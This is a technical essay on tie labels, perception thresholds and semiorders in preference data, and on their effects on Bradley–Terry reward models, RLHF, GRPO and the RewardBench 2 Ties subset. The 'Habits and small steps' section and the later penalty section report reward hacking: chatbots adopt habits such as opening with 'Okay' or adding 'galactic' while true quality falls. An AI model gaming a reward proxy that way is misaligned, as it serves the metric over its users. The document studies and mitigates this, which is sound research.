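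They also wanted to train on real ties but had no suitable human data, which they call the paper's main limitation. They used two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, to judge whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%), far below the 30–40% of draws in Chatbot Arena.

To give the ties more influence, the team trained on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs. DPO with the Rao–Kupper loss did better against ordinary DPO as this share rose, and won clearly when all the pairs were ties. But as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, ordinary DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as a full winner, and the team did not compare against a version that counted ties as half-wins.

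### Gaps that do not add up

The biased gaps can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a is 1 above b and b is 1 above c, so a is 2 above c. With ν = 3, forced choices imply a gap of 0.77 between a and b and the same between b and c. These add up to 1.54, but forced choices between a and c imply a gap of 1.61, so no single reward function can match all three pairs. The bias formula is correct for each pair separately, but Liu, Ge and Zhu's theorem assumes that one reward function matches every pair, which is false for these three responses.

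*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that Bradley–Terry scores can match the win probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds of winning sum to zero round every loop. A 50% chance of winning has log-odds of 0, and a 73% chance has log-odds of about 1. Here, going from a to b to c and back to a gives 0.77 + 0.77 − 1.61, which is −0.08 before the terms are rounded. If the developer drops the ties instead, the sum is 1.47 + 1.47 − 2.80 = 0.14. Many sets of labels pass the cycle test for threshold labels but fail this condition.

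When no scores match every pair, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this. If the three pairs in our example appear equally often, the fitted scores differ by 0.79 between neighbours and by 1.58 between a and c.

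That distortion is small, and changing the mix of pairs would keep the a–c gap between 1.54 and 1.61. The mix matters much more when the threshold is sharp. For the original mortgage labels, the predictions change as follows.

| Copies of a ≻ c for each copy of a tie | a beats b | a beats c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 58% |
| 1 | 68% | 82% |
| 10 | 84% | 97% |

The labeller is the same in every row. Only the developer's choice of which pairs to send for labelling has changed.

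More data doesn't solve this. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on simulated choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model, and on altered choices that no such model could match, though their best-fitting scores were the same. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry choices and 10.2 for the altered ones. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6. The fitted scores converged to the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining error on the altered choices came from the model's form.

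Violations of the loop condition can also reverse the order, even with balanced sampling. In one of Xing's examples, a beats b and c 60% of the time each (log-odds of 0.4), and b beats c 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). The majority prefers the better item in every pair. But over its two comparisons, b has 1.28 expected wins and a has only 1.20, so the fit ranks b first. Xing attributes this to some differences being harder to notice than others, even when they are large.

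A labeller with a single threshold can't produce this example, because if a is better than b, then a does at least as well as b against c, with or without noise. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) describes another kind of reversal, in a Bradley–Terry method that ranks items using a Markov chain instead of minimising the loss. That method can contradict the order of total wins when the data don't follow the model. With complete threshold labels, it also can't rank a worse response above a better one, because the better response does at least as well against every opponent.

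Xing tested the loop condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the items are chatbots and not individual responses. Dropping ties and pairs of chatbots with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning no scores could account for it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the evidence for a cyclic part (p = 0.06).

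A Rao–Kupper threshold probably isn't the cause, because the cyclic share is only 0.05% in the example with true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and ties dropped. Xing suggests uneven attention as the cause, but notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could have the same effect.

The loop problem goes away if the developer changes the curve that links score gaps to probabilities. With the averaged curve from the bias formula, true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 match all three pairs at once. Using that curve requires knowing ν, but *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning the curve from the data. Its method alternates between updating the scores and fitting the curve, which can have any shape that never falls. In principle, such a curve could even represent a sharp threshold, by staying at 50% for gaps between −1 and 1 and jumping to 0% below that range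 and 100% above it.

### False confidence

Dropping ties makes a model overconfident. If the threshold is sharp, the remaining labels may allow the gaps between scores to grow without limit, and if it is noisy, they exaggerate the gaps. In an experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues, this kind of overconfidence appeared with little harm to the ranking. They trained two small language models as reward models on 32,768 pairs labeled by a larger reward model, varying the share of ties and counting each tie as half a win. The table gives the small models' average loss against the larger model's probabilities and how often they picked the right winner.

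| Share of ties in training | Llama-3.2-1B: loss | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: loss | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2% | 6.48 | 93.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4% | 0.60 | 94.7% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4% | 0.58 | 95.3% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7% | 0.61 | 95.2% |

A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Both models trained without ties had a higher loss than that, even though they predicted the right winner more than 90% of the time. They must have assigned extreme probabilities to some of the pairs that they got wrong or that were nearly even. Adding ties removed most of this overconfidence and changed the accuracy by less than two percentage points.

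Counting ties as half-wins keeps the scores from becoming extreme, but the mortgage answers showed that it can't make the model certain about wins and uncertain about ties at the same time. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that reward models don't need Rao–Kupper, because a reward model only has to capture the general trend of people's preferences, not the probability of a tie. That is reasonable if the developer needs only the order and has compared the pairs about equally often. It is harder to defend if the developer uses the size of the gaps, for instance to decide which pairs are too close to keep. In the example with 14 answers, that developer would keep the tie between c and d and might throw out a's win over c.

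## What the labels leave undetermined and what optimisation does with it

A developer could avoid the distortions of the Bradley–Terry model by fitting scores under the threshold rule. The scores would then reproduce every label, but the labels would still not determine the size of most score gaps between responses. Training a chatbot on the scores depends heavily on those sizes.

### The scores that fit

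In the mortgage example, the labels are a ≻ c, a ~ b and b ~ c. With a threshold of 1 and u(c) = 0, the strict label requires u(a) to be above 1, and the ties require u(b) to be at most 1 and u(a) to be at most u(b) + 1. So u(a) can be anywhere above 1 and up to 2, and u(b) anywhere from u(a) − 1 to 1. The gap between a and b could be 0.01, with scores of 1.01, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, or it could be 1, the full threshold, with scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

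Plotted as points (u(a), u(b)), these scores fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Each side is the boundary for one label. Crossing the side where u(a) = 1 turns a ≻ c into a tie, and crossing either of the other sides turns one of the ties into a strict label.

Balof and colleagues prove the general version. They treat the threshold as another unknown and require every winner to lead by at least the threshold plus a small margin ε. For n responses, the valid solutions form an (n + 1)-dimensional polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Fixing the lowest score and the unit removes two dimensions, so the scores can still move in n − 1 directions.

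Each face of the polyhedron corresponds to a nose or a hollow, the labels at the corners of the staircase, except for a few faces that only keep the numbers from being negative. A nose is a win that could be changed to a tie, and a hollow is a tie that could be changed to a win, while all other labels stay the same and the result is still a semiorder. The other labels have no face. Among the five mortgage answers, for example, b ≻ e is not a nose, because changing it to a tie would leave b tied with all of a ≻ c ≻ e, a 3+1 pattern, which a semiorder cannot contain.

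Balof and colleagues also show that the coordinates of the polyhedron's corners are whole multiples of ε. One corner is the minimal representation, which Pirlot discovered in 1990. With ε = 1, its scores for the five mortgage answers are 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0, and its threshold is 2. The labels support these whole-number scores no better than the scores from Scott and Suppes's recipe.

Collecting more responses narrows the range only up to a point. Suppose the labeller compared responses of every possible quality without error, and we replaced each score u with u + 0.15 sin(2πu). This preserves the order of the scores and keeps any two scores that are one threshold (1 unit) apart at that distance, so every label stays the same. But it stretches some small gaps to nearly twice their size and shrinks others to about 6% of their size. Even with unlimited labels, we could only tell that a gap of 2.5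 thresholds lies between 2 and 3.

A noisy labeller reveals more than a noise-free one because, under the Rao–Kupper model, the share of wins depends on the exact reward gap. Enough repeated comparisons would therefore determine the gap, provided the shape of the noise is known.

### What the trace settles

Although the gaps are loose, their signs are not. Every point in the mortgage triangle has u(a) > u(b) > u(c), as the trace requires. A reward model that scores a above b is therefore right, even though the labeller called them a tie. Counting every unequal score on a tied pair as an error would penalise the model for correctly using the comparisons with c. (If the labeller called ties because accuracy and tone conflicted, the inference would fail.)

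With one labelled pair per prompt, there is no third response to constrain the gap further. The label a ~ b alone allows any gap from −1 to 1, and a ≻ c alone allows any gap above 1. The reward model has to get the size of the gap from other prompts, or the developer has to supply it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) supply the size themselves. Their model predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and training it requires target scores that ordinary preference data lack. In each of 273,000 pairs from the Tulu 3 preference data, they set the preferred response's target score exactly 1 above the rejected one's, and they add a Bradley–Terry loss to enforce the order.

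Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose minimising the worst-case error instead. If the developer of the mortgage chatbot wants to do this for the gaps between scores, the best scores are 1.33, 0.67 and 0. None of the three gaps is then wrong by more than two thirds of a threshold, whatever the labeller's real utilities are. No other scores guarantee a smaller maximum error, so if that is too much, the developer needs more feedback.

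### How optimisation magnifies a gap

In RLHF, the developer usually trains the chatbot to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the chatbot before this training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the standard derivation. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, which means that

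log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

where π₀ is the reference policy. Equivalently, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). A gap of g in reward therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(g/β).

In the half-win fit from the last section, the tied answers a and b have a gap of 0.756. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a over b by about 1,900. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now give b about once for every 1,900 times it gives a. The labels are consistent with any gap from just above 0 to 1 threshold, so if a threshold is worth 1 unit of reward, the multiplier can be anything from just over 1 to about 22,000.

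Best-of-n selection samples n responses from the unchanged chatbot and returns the one with the highest score, so the size of the gap between scores has no effect. If the chatbot produces a and b each half the time and a scores even slightly higher, best-of-16 returns b only when all 16 samples are b, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. The table gives the resulting odds of a over b.

| Gap in reward | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Best of 16 |
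|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 65,535 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 65,535 |
| 0.756 | 1,900 | 3.7 million | 65,535 |

These settings are realistic, since *RewardBench 2* sampled 16 responses per prompt in its best-of-n experiments and used β = 0.05 in its reinforcement learning. The KL columns show the odds under the objective's ideal policy, and real training stops well before reaching it.

For the two replies about a running routine in HH-RLHF, the reward gap averaged almost zero across ten reward models but had a standard deviation of 0.22. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.22 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring reply by 9. The reply that benefits would depend mostly on which of the ten models the developer used.

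Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, can magnify small gaps in another way. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and pushes the chatbot towards those that score above the group's average. In its original form, it also divides each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses, this keeps only the sign of the gap between them. Larger groups also lose the scale of the gaps, so scores of 1.51, 0.76 and 0 produce the same push as scores a hundred times closer together.

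Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this division for a failure in image generation. Reward models often give almost equal scores to similar images of the same prompt, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives these small differences a large effect on training. Images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another, while the scores kept rising.

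### Habits and small steps

If the labeller can't tell a from b, it is often harmless for the chatbot to always give a on that one prompt. But a reward model can score the same kind of response slightly higher on thousands of prompts, and the effect on the chatbot's responses is then easy to notice.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one chatbot as a counsellor and another as a story writer, each on a Bradley–Terry reward model. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless. A labeller comparing two replies that differed only in that word would probably call them a tie. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps,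 but the counsellor's score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

A chain of unnoticeable steps can also add up within a single prompt. Suppose each round of training adds another wordy paragraph to the mortgage answer and makes it 0.6 of a JND worse. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every test is a tie, yet after five rounds the answer is three JNDs worse than the original. A comparison with the original would have revealed a noticeable difference after two rounds.

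The KL penalty has a similar weakness if the developer makes the latest chatbot the new reference after each round, because the exponents add up. With β = 0.5, a gap of 0.756 multiplies the odds by only 4.5 in one round, but after five rounds with the same reward model, the total multiplier is again about 1,900. Keeping the original reference prevents this accumulation.

The same process can be useful when the reward model has the direction right. Optimising against a reward model that recovers the trace can improve a chatbot through a series of steps, each too small for the labeller to see.

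### What a difference is worth on another prompt

Setting δ = 1 on every prompt implicitly treats a barely noticeable difference as worth the same everywhere. That difference might be a slightly better rhyme in a limerick, or a missing warning in an answer about the dose of a medicine. Labels never compare responses to different prompts, so they can't be used to test this assumption.

In theory, this affects only how far the chatbot moves from its reference policy on each prompt, because the best policy for one prompt doesn't depend on the rewards for another. In practice, one network answers both prompts, so a change that improves one answer may harm the other. If the two prompts are equally common, a change that improves the limerick by 1.5 thresholds and worsens the medical answer by 1.2 raises the average reward.

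Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose collecting the missing information. A labeller sees two comparisons, possibly from different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. The weaker preference's gap then becomes a margin that the stronger one has to exceed:

loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap).

Training treats the weaker gap as a constant, because the optimiser could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also had to cap the margins to stop the loss from exploding.

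Such judgements would help even within one prompt. If the mortgage labeller said that a and b differ by more than b and c do, the gap between a and b would have to be over half a threshold. Without that judgement, it could be almost zero. Ties already provide some of this information, because under the threshold rule any strictly ranked pair has a larger gap than any tied pair on the same prompt.

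In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues inferred which preference was stronger from language models' scores for responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, not from human labels. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B with versions of DPO. When each preference was the stronger one equally often, the model picked the right winner about 8 percentage points more often than the best of the alternatives, which included a version that used the true score differences as margins. But the gain came from weak preferences, and the model did worse on strong ones. Choosing the pairs of preferences at random gave lower accuracy but better generated responses. Using margins to improve accuracy on close comparisons may therefore make a chatbot's responses worse.

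A fixed margin, which requires every preferred response to outscore the other by the same extra amount, takes less work. But it adds no information about which differences matter more, and it doesn't bring the scores of tied responses closer together unless the data include the ties.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* has 102 prompts. One is a request for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and unlimited wrong ones. The score combines accuracy with a condition on the gaps between rewards.

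Let H and L be the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and W the highest score among the wrong ones. The condition on the gaps is then L − W > H − L. When it holds, the developer can choose a threshold δ that is at least H − L and less than L − W. Under the threshold rule, all the correct answers then tie and each beats every wrong answer. When the condition fails, no δ achieves both results.

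It doesn't require the same threshold on every prompt, and it shows little about how a trained chatbot would behave. Suppose a reward model gives the seven colours scores of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.6, and gives the best wrong answer −0.7. The spread is 0.6 and the margin is 0.7, so the model passes. If the reference policy named each colour equally often, a chatbot optimised with β = 0.1 would name the highest-scoring colour 63% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 0.16% of the time. It would almost never give the wrong answer, but it would lose most of its variety.

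Scores on this subset vary widely even among the leading models in the 2025 paper. Two versions of LMUnit, which use a language model as a judge, scored highest of these, at 90.6 and 90.1. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. The *RewardBench 2* team also trained its own Bradley–Terry models on pairs with a winner and a loser. The table gives the Ties scores of its best models for three starting points and two datasets.

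| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

With only 102 prompts, differences of a few points could be chance, but the larger ones probably aren't. A reward model can evidently learn to score equally good answers close together without training on any tie labels, and how well it does this depends a lot on the language model it starts from. Size also helps. With both datasets, the 70B Tulu model scored 83.1 and the 8B model scored 60.6.

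There is less evidence on newer models, partly because researchers often leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped it because it didn't fit the evaluation setting. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also dropped it and, in the other subsets, counted a judge as wrong whenever the correct answer tied for the top score. Developers of AI judges can at least ask for the behaviour directly, as in *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), where the starting instructions tell the judge to keep the scores of correct answers close together and save larger gaps for wrong ones.

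### Flattening small gaps

A developer might prefer to delete every gap below the threshold and keep the rest. No new set of scores can do this for the mortgage answers, because their labels don't fit the sign rule. Rounding also fails. If the developer rounds the mortgage scores of 1.51, 0.76 and 0 down to whole numbers, b and c become equal, but the gap between a and b grows from 0.75 to 1.

The flattening has to happen pair by pair. With GRPO, the developer could reward each response by the number of responses in its group that it noticeably beats, minus the number that noticeably beat it. A group containing all three mortgage answers would get rewards of 1, 0 and −1, while a group containing only a and b would get 0 for both. This reward keeps the trace if the group contains the evidence for it and otherwise has no effect. But the method needs a reward model whose gaps are reliable enough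 for a cutoff, and in the example with 14 answers, a tied pair had a larger Bradley–Terry gap than a pair with a clear winner.

*Pref-GRPO* does something similar without the threshold. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This reduced the drift in colours and raised the overall score on the team's own benchmark by 5.84%. But every comparison has a winner, so if the model consistently ranks four almost identical images, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as if the differences were large. With a tie option worth half a win, all four would get 1/2 and optimisation would not favour any of them.

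Groups that don't push the chatbot in any direction are also the main drawback of flattening, because it learns nothing from them. *PAPO* (2026) measured this for rewards that only record whether an answer is correct. As Qwen2.5-7B improved, the share of samples that gave no training signal rose from about 40% to 69%, and its accuracy levelled off. As the chatbot's responses became more alike, flattened preference rewards would probably cause the same problem.

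A developer can try to identify which gaps are reliable instead of applying one cutoff to all of them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the smallest change to the reward model that would move a response from above the group's average to below it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response in two ways and reduces the influence of poorly supported scores before normalising the group. This improved quality on a medical reasoning task, as rated by an independent judge. Both methods address errors in the reward model, so neither would help with a gap that the reward model predicts with high confidence but the labeller can't see.

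For best-of-n, the simplest remedy is to choose at random among all the responses within δ of the top score. This gives up some quality, but never enough for the labeller to notice, and small losses can't accumulate because every response is compared with the top one. Another option is to decline to choose in uncertain cases, though someone still has to deal with them. *Diffusion Reward Models* estimates the probability that the runner-up is better than the winner. Rejecting the 30% of cases with the highest probability raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five tasks, including a rise from 50.8% to 57.0% on mathematics.

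The way a benchmark handles ties can make a reward model that declares them look better or worse than it is. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, VisionReward declared ties on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh of nine models when ties count as wrong, and second when ties are left out, as they are in most benchmarks. A developer comparing models before and after flattening should therefore report the tie rate along with the accuracy.

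### Tie-aware losses, penalties and a larger β

Training on ties brings the scores of tied responses closer together but doesn't make them equal. The gap of 0.756 came from a fit that already included both ties as half-wins. Even the Rao–Kupper loss in Chen and colleagues' translation experiments left a typical gap of 1.3 between the scores of tied translations. With β = 0.1, optimising against a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring translation over the other by about 440,000.

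Baldo and colleagues corrected the reward during training instead of changing the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the chatbot's recent responses, looks for habits that seem to raise the reward, and writes a penalty for at most one of them. A second model checks every response against the current penalties and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one that applies. The counselling chatbot ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the story writer at 60.5 instead of 54.8 on a creative writing test. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent the problem. The method has to run a judge on every response, and it can catch a habit only after it has appeared in several. The 0.5 penalty is also another gap chosen by the developer rather than the labeller.

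A larger β weakens the reward's effect on every pair, whether tied or not. To keep the odds between tied mortgage answers at 2 to 1, the developer needs a β of about 1.09, but then the odds of a over c are only 4 to 1. The two tied gaps are equal and add up to the gap between a and c, so the odds for the strict pair are always the square of the odds for each tied pair. No β can therefore keep the tied pairs close to even while strongly favouring a over c.

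*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward makes a policy settle on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty opposes this tendency without removing its cause. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which leads the policy to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With scores of 1.51, 0.76 and 0, the chatbot would give answer a two thirds of the time and answer b one third. For preference rewards, these proportions depend on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every score changes no Bradley–Terry prediction, but the chatbot would then give the three answers 36%, 33% and 31% of the time.

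## Labels pooled from people with different thresholds

So far, one labeller has supplied all the labels for a prompt. Reward models are usually trained on labels from many people, and even if each person's labels fit a scalar with a threshold, the pooled labels may not.

Pooled labels still respect the shared order of the answers when labellers differ only in their thresholds. Suppose three labellers all give the mortgage answers a, b and c utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, but have thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The most sensitive labeller gives three strict labels, the middle one gives the original mortgage labels, and the least sensitive one calls every pair a tie. If ties count as half-wins, the better answer's share of the points is one half plus half the fraction of labellers whose threshold is below the gap. So a gets 67% against b and 83% against c. A larger gap never lowers the share,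 so the pooled labels also carry some information about the size of the gaps. The majority labels also form a semiorder, whose threshold is the median, 1.

### When people rank the responses differently

Suppose Ana and Ben compare the two prose answers, a (correct) and b (flawed), and the two bulleted answers, c (correct) and d (flawed). Ana cares most about prose and ranks them a, b, c, d. Ben wants bullet points and ranks them c, d, a, b. Neither reports a tie, so each person's labels fit the sign rule. But they agree only that a ≻ b and c ≻ d. If the developer records their disagreements as ties, the pooled labels form the 2+2 pattern, which no scalar with a threshold can fit.

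A Bradley–Terry model trained on both sets of labels scores a and c at 1.10 and b and d at 0. It therefore predicts that a beats b 75% of the time, although Ana and Ben agree on that pair. It also predicts 75% for a against d, where they are evenly split.

If Ben had ranked the answers d, a, b, c, the agreed labels would have formed the 3+1 pattern. Keeping only unanimous preferences works like the rule of a single labeller who won't trade one quality for another, with each person's ranking taking the place of a quality. Two people can therefore produce any transitive pattern on up to five responses, because two qualities can.

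Majority voting can do worse. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third labeller, Cleo, compare three other answers, and each has a threshold of 1.

| Utility | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

If they could detect every difference, a would beat b, b would beat c, and c would beat a, each by two votes to one. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. With their actual thresholds, each person notices only the difference between their best and worst answers. Ana reports a ≻ c, Ben reports b ≻ a and Cleo reports c ≻ b, and all the other labels are ties. No two people report opposite preferences on the same pair, but the three strict labels form a cycle in the opposite direction to the majority cycle. This happens because, on every pair, two people have a slight preference that they label as a tie, while the third reports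 a larger preference for the other answer. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, whether the developer drops the ties or counts them as half-wins.

### Weighting by sensitivity

Different thresholds can create a reward gap even with just two people and two responses. Suppose Ana prefers x to y, while Ben leans towards y by less than his threshold and reports a tie. Counting the tie as half a win for each response gives x 1.5 of the 2 points, or 75%, so the Bradley–Terry gap is log 3, or 1.10. If Ben's threshold were low enough for him to report his preference, the labels would split evenly and the gap would be 0. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of x over y by 3^10, or about 59,000. Dropping the tie is worse, because it leaves only Ana's label and the gap can then grow without limit.

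If 40% of labellers notice a difference and prefer x, while the other 60% lean towards y too slightly to notice and so report a tie, x gets 70% of the points when ties are split evenly. As long as everyone else reports a tie, the labellers who notice a difference decide which response scores higher, however few they are.

This may be reasonable if one threshold represents the same amount of value for everyone. Ana then gains more than one threshold from x and Ben loses less than one, so x is better in total. But a label doesn't record how far a preference exceeds the threshold. If two people prefer x by 1.2 thresholds each and a third prefers y by 5, x gets 67% of the points, although y is better by 2.6 thresholds in total.

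### A noticeable difference as a common unit

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that just perceivable increments of pleasure count equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a version of this from three main premises about how society should allocate goods:

1. Each person i follows the threshold rule, with utility uᵢ and threshold δᵢ.
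2. Society's preferences also follow the threshold rule, with threshold δ₀.
3. If an allocation changes what only one person receives, society prefers the change exactly when that person does.

Dividing a person's utility by their threshold changes none of their labels, so "Ana prefers x by two thresholds and Ben prefers y by one" describes what they would choose. But choices alone don't imply that Ana's two thresholds matter more than Ben's one, so they support only part of the argument.

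The third premise, which Argenziano and Gilboa call Consistency, supplies that step. Suppose one person's utility rises by exactly their threshold and nobody else is affected. The person doesn't notice, so society mustn't either, and its utility rises by at most δ₀. Any larger improvement is noticeable, so society must prefer it. If utilities are continuous, society's utility therefore rises by exactly δ₀, whoever the person is and whatever the others have. Adding up such steps gives

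u₀ = constant + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ

for allocations that are whole numbers of thresholds apart for each person. In between, the theorem guarantees only that society's utility is continuous and rises with each person's. It also assumes that each person's utility has no upper or lower limit.

Without the requirement that society ignore whatever the affected person can't notice, society could give some people extra weight or combine utilities in some way other than adding them. One might reject this requirement on the grounds that a small benefit is still a benefit.

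Consistency applies only when the others receive exactly what they had before. A stronger axiom would let one person's noticeable gain determine society's preference whenever nobody else notices a loss. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that society would then approve of everyone giving one person a cent, and that changing the recipient could create a cycle. The strict labels of Ana, Ben and Cleo form a cycle for the same reason. An earlier derivation, published by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in 1975, avoids cycles by requiring at least half the people to notice a gain. With two people, one is enough, so this axiom favours x when Ana prefers it and Ben reports a tie. Argenziano and Gilboa object that such rules feel deceptive because they let society take small amounts from people without their noticing.

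A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can't change what one person receives without changing it for everyone. To apply the theorem, a developer has to imagine giving each user a different answer, derive the weights from those cases, and then use the weights to choose a shared answer.

Using thresholds to weigh one person's preferences against another's gives plausible results in some cases. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, a parking space near the entrance should go to a disabled driver because that driver notices every extra hundred metres. But they also discuss a wine expert who notices many differences between a fine wine and an ordinary one, and a layperson who notices few. Counting noticeable differences gives the expert the fine wine. They reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, so a calculation that included the future might give the layperson some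 of it now.

That reply doesn't help when the difference in sensitivity is permanent or has little to do with what is at stake. Suppose a copy editor and a patient compare two answers about the dose of a medicine. The copy editor prefers x by five thresholds because of its punctuation, and the patient prefers y by two because its warning is clearer. Adding up the thresholds favours x, though the patient has far more to lose. Each of the copy editor's five steps is a real preference but may be a very mild one, because people can notice small differences without caring much about them.

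The threshold in a dataset also depends on how readily people use the tie button. Annotators whose firm trains them to hedge will appear less sensitive and lose influence, as will a labeller who reports ties because accuracy and tone conflict. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) argue in an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, that people can't easily manipulate their weights, because pretending to be less sensitive reduces a person's weight and people can't pretend to be more sensitive by reporting differences they can't detect. This argument is less convincing for text, because a labeller who picks the shorter response whenever two seem equally good would look highly sensitive, even on repeated comparisons.

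### Graded labels as population shares

Liu, Pan and colleagues treat a graded label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer a response, which avoids comparing strengths of preference. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. "Same as" then means 50%, and the developer can put these numbers directly into the Bradley–Terry loss.

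Liu, Pan and colleagues assume only that labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer x. Suppose 80% of people prefer x and labels can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The labels are unbiased if, for example, 60% are 1 and 40% are 0.5. They compare this to a contest Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

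Thresholds can break this assumption if labellers report their own preferences. Suppose again that 80% of people lean towards x and 20% towards y. If everyone who leans towards y notices the difference, but only half of those who lean towards x do, the average label is 0.6. If nobody who leans towards x notices it, the average is 0.4, which puts y ahead even though most people lean towards x. In general, the error is half the difference between the share of people who lean towards x but don't report it and the share who lean towards y but don't report it. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error, because the missing preferences don't cancel out.

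One way to keep the assumption is to define the share by forced choices, because counting a tie as half a win gives the same result on average as settling it with a coin flip. But the share then measures which response people would pick rather than which they value more.

Asking labellers to estimate the population's view, as the proposed guideline does, creates another problem. If they all know what share of people prefer the first option and pick the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1, they all answer 1 when the share is 80% and 0.5 when it is 70%. Well-informed labellers would have to randomise for their labels to be unbiased. If they round instead, and the shares follow a Bradley–Terry model, they report a tie whenever the share is between 25% and 75%, which is equivalent to a score gap below 1.10. Their labels then form a semiorder, even if no individual in the population has a threshold.

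The share of people who prefer an answer also can't replace a measure of how strongly they prefer it. If everyone slightly prefers an answer without a typo, "slightly better" describes how they feel, but the share is 100%. If 75% love an answer and 25% find it offensive, the guideline gives the label "slightly better", even though nobody thinks the answer is slightly better.

### What pooled labels can reveal

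Many datasets don't record who gave which label. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if people without a preference flip a fair coin, anonymous forced choices reveal only the net preference for each pair. The 75% share for x could then come from any of the populations below.

| Population | Ties, if offered | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer |
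|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer x, half see no difference | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 75% always prefer x, 25% always prefer y | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Everyone picks x 75% of the time | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

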